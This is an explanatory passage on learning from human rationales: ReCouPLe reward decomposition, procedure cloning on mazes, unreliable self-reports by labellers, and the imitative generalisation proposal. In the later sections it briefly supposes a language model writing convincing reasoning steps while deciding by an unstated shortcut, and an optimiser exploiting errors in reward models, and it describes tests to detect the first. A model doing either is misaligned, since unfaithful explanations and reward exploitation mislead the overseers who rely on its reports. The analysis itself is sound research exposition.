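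The reward model turns each attempt by the robot into a list of numbers, φ. A fixed language model turns the description of the task into another list, θ, and the rationale into a third, ψ. The reward is φ · θ, which ReCouPLe splits into two parts:

reason part = (φ · ψ)(ψ · θ) / |ψ|²

remainder = φ · θ − reason part

The reason part uses only the component of φ in the direction of the rationale. ReCouPLe trains this part to predict the preference with the Bradley–Terry formula. A stricter version also penalises the squared difference between the two attempts' remainders. Another term keeps the reason part from making up the whole reward.

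For example, let ψ be (1, 0) and θ be (1, 1). Suppose the reward model assigns the list φ = (0, 2) to the preferred attempt and (0, 0) to the other. The total rewards are 2 and 0, so ordinary training has a penalty of 0.13. But both reason parts are 0, so ReCouPLe predicts the choice no better than chance and has a penalty of 0.69, plus a penalty for the difference of 2 between the remainders. If the preferred attempt's list were (2, 0) instead, the reason part would explain the choice and the remainders would be equal.

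The rationale alone doesn't guarantee that the first number measures size. With a single task, the reward model could represent redness in the direction that stands for "the cube is larger" and still fit all the data. Hwang and colleagues train on several tasks with the same rationale. The larger cube is red when the robot's task is to pick it up and blue when the task is to place it in a bin, so size explains both sets of choices and redness doesn't. A reward model could still learn "red when picking up, blue when placing", but it would need a separate rule for each task.

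The table shows how often the reward models preferred the right attempt when tested with the colours swapped. The last three rows are for the stricter version of ReCouPLe.

| Training | Picking up | Placing |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only, one task at a time | 54.0% | 83.0% |
| Comparisons only, both tasks together | 60.0% | 82.0% |
| Both tasks, with the rationale as a side task | 62.0% | 80.0% |
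| ReCouPLe, rationales for 25% of pairs | 78.3% | 94.0% |
| ReCouPLe, rationales for 50% of pairs | 76.7% | 94.7% |
| ReCouPLe, rationales for all pairs | 82.0% | 94.0% |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that a few rationales are enough to improve the whole dataset. That is encouraging, since reasons are harder to collect than choices, but they tested an easy case in which every pair had the same rationale. The missing rationales would have given the reward model no new information. A labeller with a dozen different reasons might have to state them much more often.

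The method also helped when the rationales varied. In simulated tasks with a small puck, a program chose each rationale from several options, such as "lifts puck cleanly" or "finishes at goal spot". Hwang and colleagues trained reward models on three tasks and tested them on a fourth. Accuracy was 54.7% with comparisons only and 66.3% with the stricter version of ReCouPLe. In another test, background colour was correlated with the preferred attempts during training, and the researchers then reversed the correlation. Accuracy on one of the two tasks was 36.7% without rationales and 79.3% with a looser version of ReCouPLe.

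The looser version only encourages the reason part to differ by more than the remainder. It suits a person who has several reasons for a choice but mentions one. If the officer prefers an applicant for her income and her lack of debts, but mentions only income, the stricter version treats the effect of debts as an error, while the looser version allows debts to matter, though less than income. The drawback of this tolerance is that with swapped colours the looser version scored only 63.3% on picking up and 80.7% on placing, about the same as comparisons alone.

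A program, rather than people, generated all of these preferences and rationales. For the cubes, it always preferred attempts with the larger cube and gave size as the reason. For the puck tasks, it was more likely to cite a feature the more that feature had contributed to the preferred attempt's advantage. If a better grip contributed 2 points, a shorter distance to the goal contributed 1 point, and no other feature contributed, it would cite the grip 73% of the time. This imitates a person who sometimes gives a lesser reason, but not one who consistently overlooks an important one.

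### Copying the steps of a search

A labeller who gives a rationale names a feature that mattered but doesn't explain how they used it. In *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning*, Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) train a learner on both each action and the steps that led to it. Their simplest expert is a program that finds its way through mazes. In this small maze, the robot can move to any neighbouring square except the wall.

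| Robot | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Wall | C | D |
| Goal | E | F |

The expert uses breadth-first search. This marks every square reachable in one move, then in two, and so on, and records the move that reached each square.

| Round | Squares newly marked, with the move that reached them |
|---|---|
| 1 | A (right) |
| 2 | B (right), C (down) |
| 3 | D (down), E (down) |
| 4 | F (down), goal (left) |

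The program then traces the route back from the goal through E, C and A to the robot. The first move is therefore to the right, even though the goal is straight below.

Behavioural cloning trains on the picture of the maze and the answer "right". Procedure cloning trains on the picture, a snapshot of the marks after each round, a snapshot after each step back, and then the answer. Write s for the picture, x₀ to x_L for the snapshots, and a for the move. The two errors are

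behavioural cloning: −log P(a | s)

procedure cloning: −log P(x₀ | s) − log P(x₁ | x₀, s) − … − log P(a | x₀, …, x_L, s)

In the maze, each snapshot contains everything the search needs for its next step, so Yang and colleagues train a single network to predict each snapshot from only the one before it. In a new maze, the network produces its own snapshots, without needing to run the original search program, until the trail reaches the robot's square. It then makes the move recorded there.

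The experiment used 5 to 40 mazes for training and 10 new ones for testing. Procedure cloning reached 100% success on new mazes, while behavioural cloning never reached the goal in those 32 squares across. Behavioural cloning succeeded almost every time on the mazes it had trained on, so its network was large enough for the task. The methods probably differed because each step of the search marks the free squares next to those already marked, which is nearly the same operation everywhere, whereas moving a single distant wall can change the best first move.

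Yang and colleagues also trained a learner to predict the same snapshots as a side task. It predicted both the move and the snapshots from the picture, but didn't use the snapshots to choose the move. This helped in smaller mazes but not in the largest ones. Predicting rationales as a side task had also made little difference in the experiments with the cubes. Extra labels seem to help much more when the learner's answer has to depend on them.

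The method also helped when the records were less complete. In one task, two robot arms swept particles into bowls. The expert program first calculated where to move, using information the learner didn't have. A learner that predicted this location before choosing its action scored 83.9% on the task's measure of success, compared with 78.2% for the best earlier method. In five simple video games, the expert was a program that explored possible futures. The learner was trained only on the best future the expert found, working backwards from its final scene. It outscored the other imitators in harder and less predictable versions of the games.

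Procedure cloning comes closer than the other methods to transmitting the labeller's computation, but only at the level of detail the trainer records. Within each round, the network may work out the next marks quite differently from the search program. The trainer also has to decide how to represent the steps, and predicting them takes more computing than predicting the action alone. There are no equivalent snapshots of a radiologist's reasoning. Yang and colleagues suggest asking a human demonstrator to explain her thinking, but this would give the trainer her description of the steps instead of a record of them.

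For a language model, the steps can be written sentences. Researchers had already trained language models to write out the steps of mathematical problems before Yang and colleagues applied the idea to actions. A person can also label each step separately. Suppose a model calculates 6 × 4 − 4 by writing "6 × 4 = 26" and then "26 − 4 = 20". The final answer is correct because the two mistakes cancel, so training on a label for the answer alone would reinforce them. Step labels would mark both lines as wrong, and training on those labels would discourage both mistakes.

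### When the stated reason is not the real one

The maze snapshots are accurate because the search program produced them as it ran, but the officer can only report what she believes about her own decisions. Suppose she is more lenient with applicants who write well, doesn't notice this, and always gives income as her reason. The stricter version of ReCouPLe would then push the learner towards the rule she states, whereas ordinary training would push it towards the one she follows.

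Which of these is better depends on why her report is wrong. If the officer would be embarrassed to learn about her leniency and want the bank to correct it, her stated reason is a better guide to her aims than her decisions are. But suppose a dermatologist recognises melanomas by a texture she can't describe, and says she looks for ragged outlines. In the earlier example, 80% of melanomas had ragged outlines, so a learner that relied only on outlines would miss the other 20%, including those she had caught.

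Random mistakes in reasons, like those in labels, tend to cancel out over many files. But if the officer always leaves out the same feature, collecting more reasons makes the learner more confident that the feature doesn't matter.

A trainer can check her reasons without relying on her self-knowledge. The auditor could rewrite the letters in 100 files, change nothing else, and return the files to her much later. If she changes 15 decisions and would have changed only one or two with the original letters, the writing affects her decisions, even if she says it doesn't. These checks take some of her time, but the bank could run them on a small sample and still collect reasons for the rest.

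The same kind of check works on a learner that writes out its steps. In the maze version of procedure cloning, the move depends only on the final snapshot, so erasing the trail must affect the move. In the more general formula, the answer can also depend on the original input. The same is true of a language model, which can still read the question when it writes its answer. It could learn to write convincing steps and then choose the answer by a shortcut that never appears in them. A tester can check for this by changing a number in the written steps and letting the model continue. If the answer stays the same when it should change, the steps did not determine it.

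Training a model on people's reasons can therefore improve its explanations without improving its decisions. When Wahi changed the prompt for a system that identified defects, the system's explanations also improved but its decisions did not.

### Judging explanations instead of distant cases

People can also judge an explanation they didn't produce. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, an essay based on work with Paul Christiano at OpenAI, proposes that people judge possible rules for the labels before anyone relies on them in new conditions. Its example is a set of dog photographs labelled by breed, in which every husky is on snow. The trainer wants to label a second set, where some huskies are on grass. The labellers know what dogs are but can't identify the breeds.

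Two instructions fit the first set equally well. One is that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. The other is that a picture shows a husky if its lower half is mostly white. There is no particular reason for a neural network to learn the first instruction rather than the second, but a person has a reason to prefer the first, even if she has never seen a husky.

The procedure begins by training two models to predict human judgements. For the first, people judge how plausible various instructions are before they consider the labelled photographs. For the second, people read an instruction, look at a photograph and judge how likely each breed is if the instruction is right.

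A computer then searches for the instruction z with the highest value of

log P(z) + log P(y₁ | x₁, z) + … + log P(yₙ | xₙ, z)

The first term is how plausible people find the instruction, and the others measure how well a person following it would predict the n labels. As the search reaches new kinds of instruction, people judge some of those too, and the trainer updates both models.

Suppose people give the fluffy-dog instruction a probability of 1 in 100 and the white-pixel instruction 1 in a million. With natural logarithms, the first terms are −4.6 and −13.8. If the instructions predict the labels equally well, the fluffy-dog instruction scores 9.2 higher, however many photographs there are. If the white-pixel instruction scored 0.1 higher on each label, it would overtake the fluffy-dog instruction after about 92 photographs. The formula has the same structure as the message-length account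 of simplicity, but it uses human plausibility instead of the number of bits needed to describe a rule.

In the last stage, people use the winning instruction to label a sample of the second set. A model trains on these labels and then labels the rest of that set. Because it trains on the same kind of photograph it labels, it doesn't have to guess how the first set's labels extend to huskies on grass. People already decided that when they chose between instructions.

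People apply the instruction to produce the new labels, so it affects the answers directly. Unlike a rationale, it doesn't have to be true of anyone's past reasoning. A system that only had to give a plausible explanation with its predictions could still make them in a way the explanation doesn't describe.

The procedure is meant for cases where the labelled data contain a pattern too complicated for people to find by themselves. People wouldn't need it if they could write a guide to dog breeds on their own. The goal is to get the answers people would give if they had been able to learn from all the data.

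The essay describes the idea as "more of a research proposal than an algorithm". *Notes on Learning the Prior* traces it to Christiano's view that neural networks start with the wrong prior, meaning that before seeing the data, they find different rules plausible than people do. The notes treat the idea as an instructive exercise, not a complete plan.

One unsolved problem is how to find good instructions. A program can't improve a long text through the small numerical adjustments used to train a network. The essay suggests having people propose changes and training a model to imitate their proposals. But the search could also exploit errors in the two models of human judgement, much as optimising a language model can exploit errors in a reward model. For example, it could find an instruction that the first model rates as plausible but people would reject. Asking people about new instructions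 as the search finds them should help, though retraining reward models in the same way brought smaller gains each time.

People must also be able to understand the instruction. Everything a network knows about images might fill a text too long for anyone to read. The essay suggests that other AI systems might find the relevant parts and help people judge them, but those systems would have to be trustworthy too. Some knowledge may be impossible to put into words. People recognise dogs partly by patterns they can't describe, and it is even less clear what instructions would let someone predict how a protein folds.

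The instruction could instead be a neural network with notes on what its parts do. The note on one unit might be "dogs' ears" and the note on another "fluffy coat". Even a blind person could then label a photograph by checking which units were active, without following a calculation over every pixel. But a network could contain a snow detector with the note "husky", and its answers would still fit all the labels in the first set. To reject it, people would have to notice that the "husky" unit doesn't depend on ears, tail or coat. They could probably do that for a small network trained on dogs. Nobody knows whether everything a large network has learned can be described in notes that people could understand and check.
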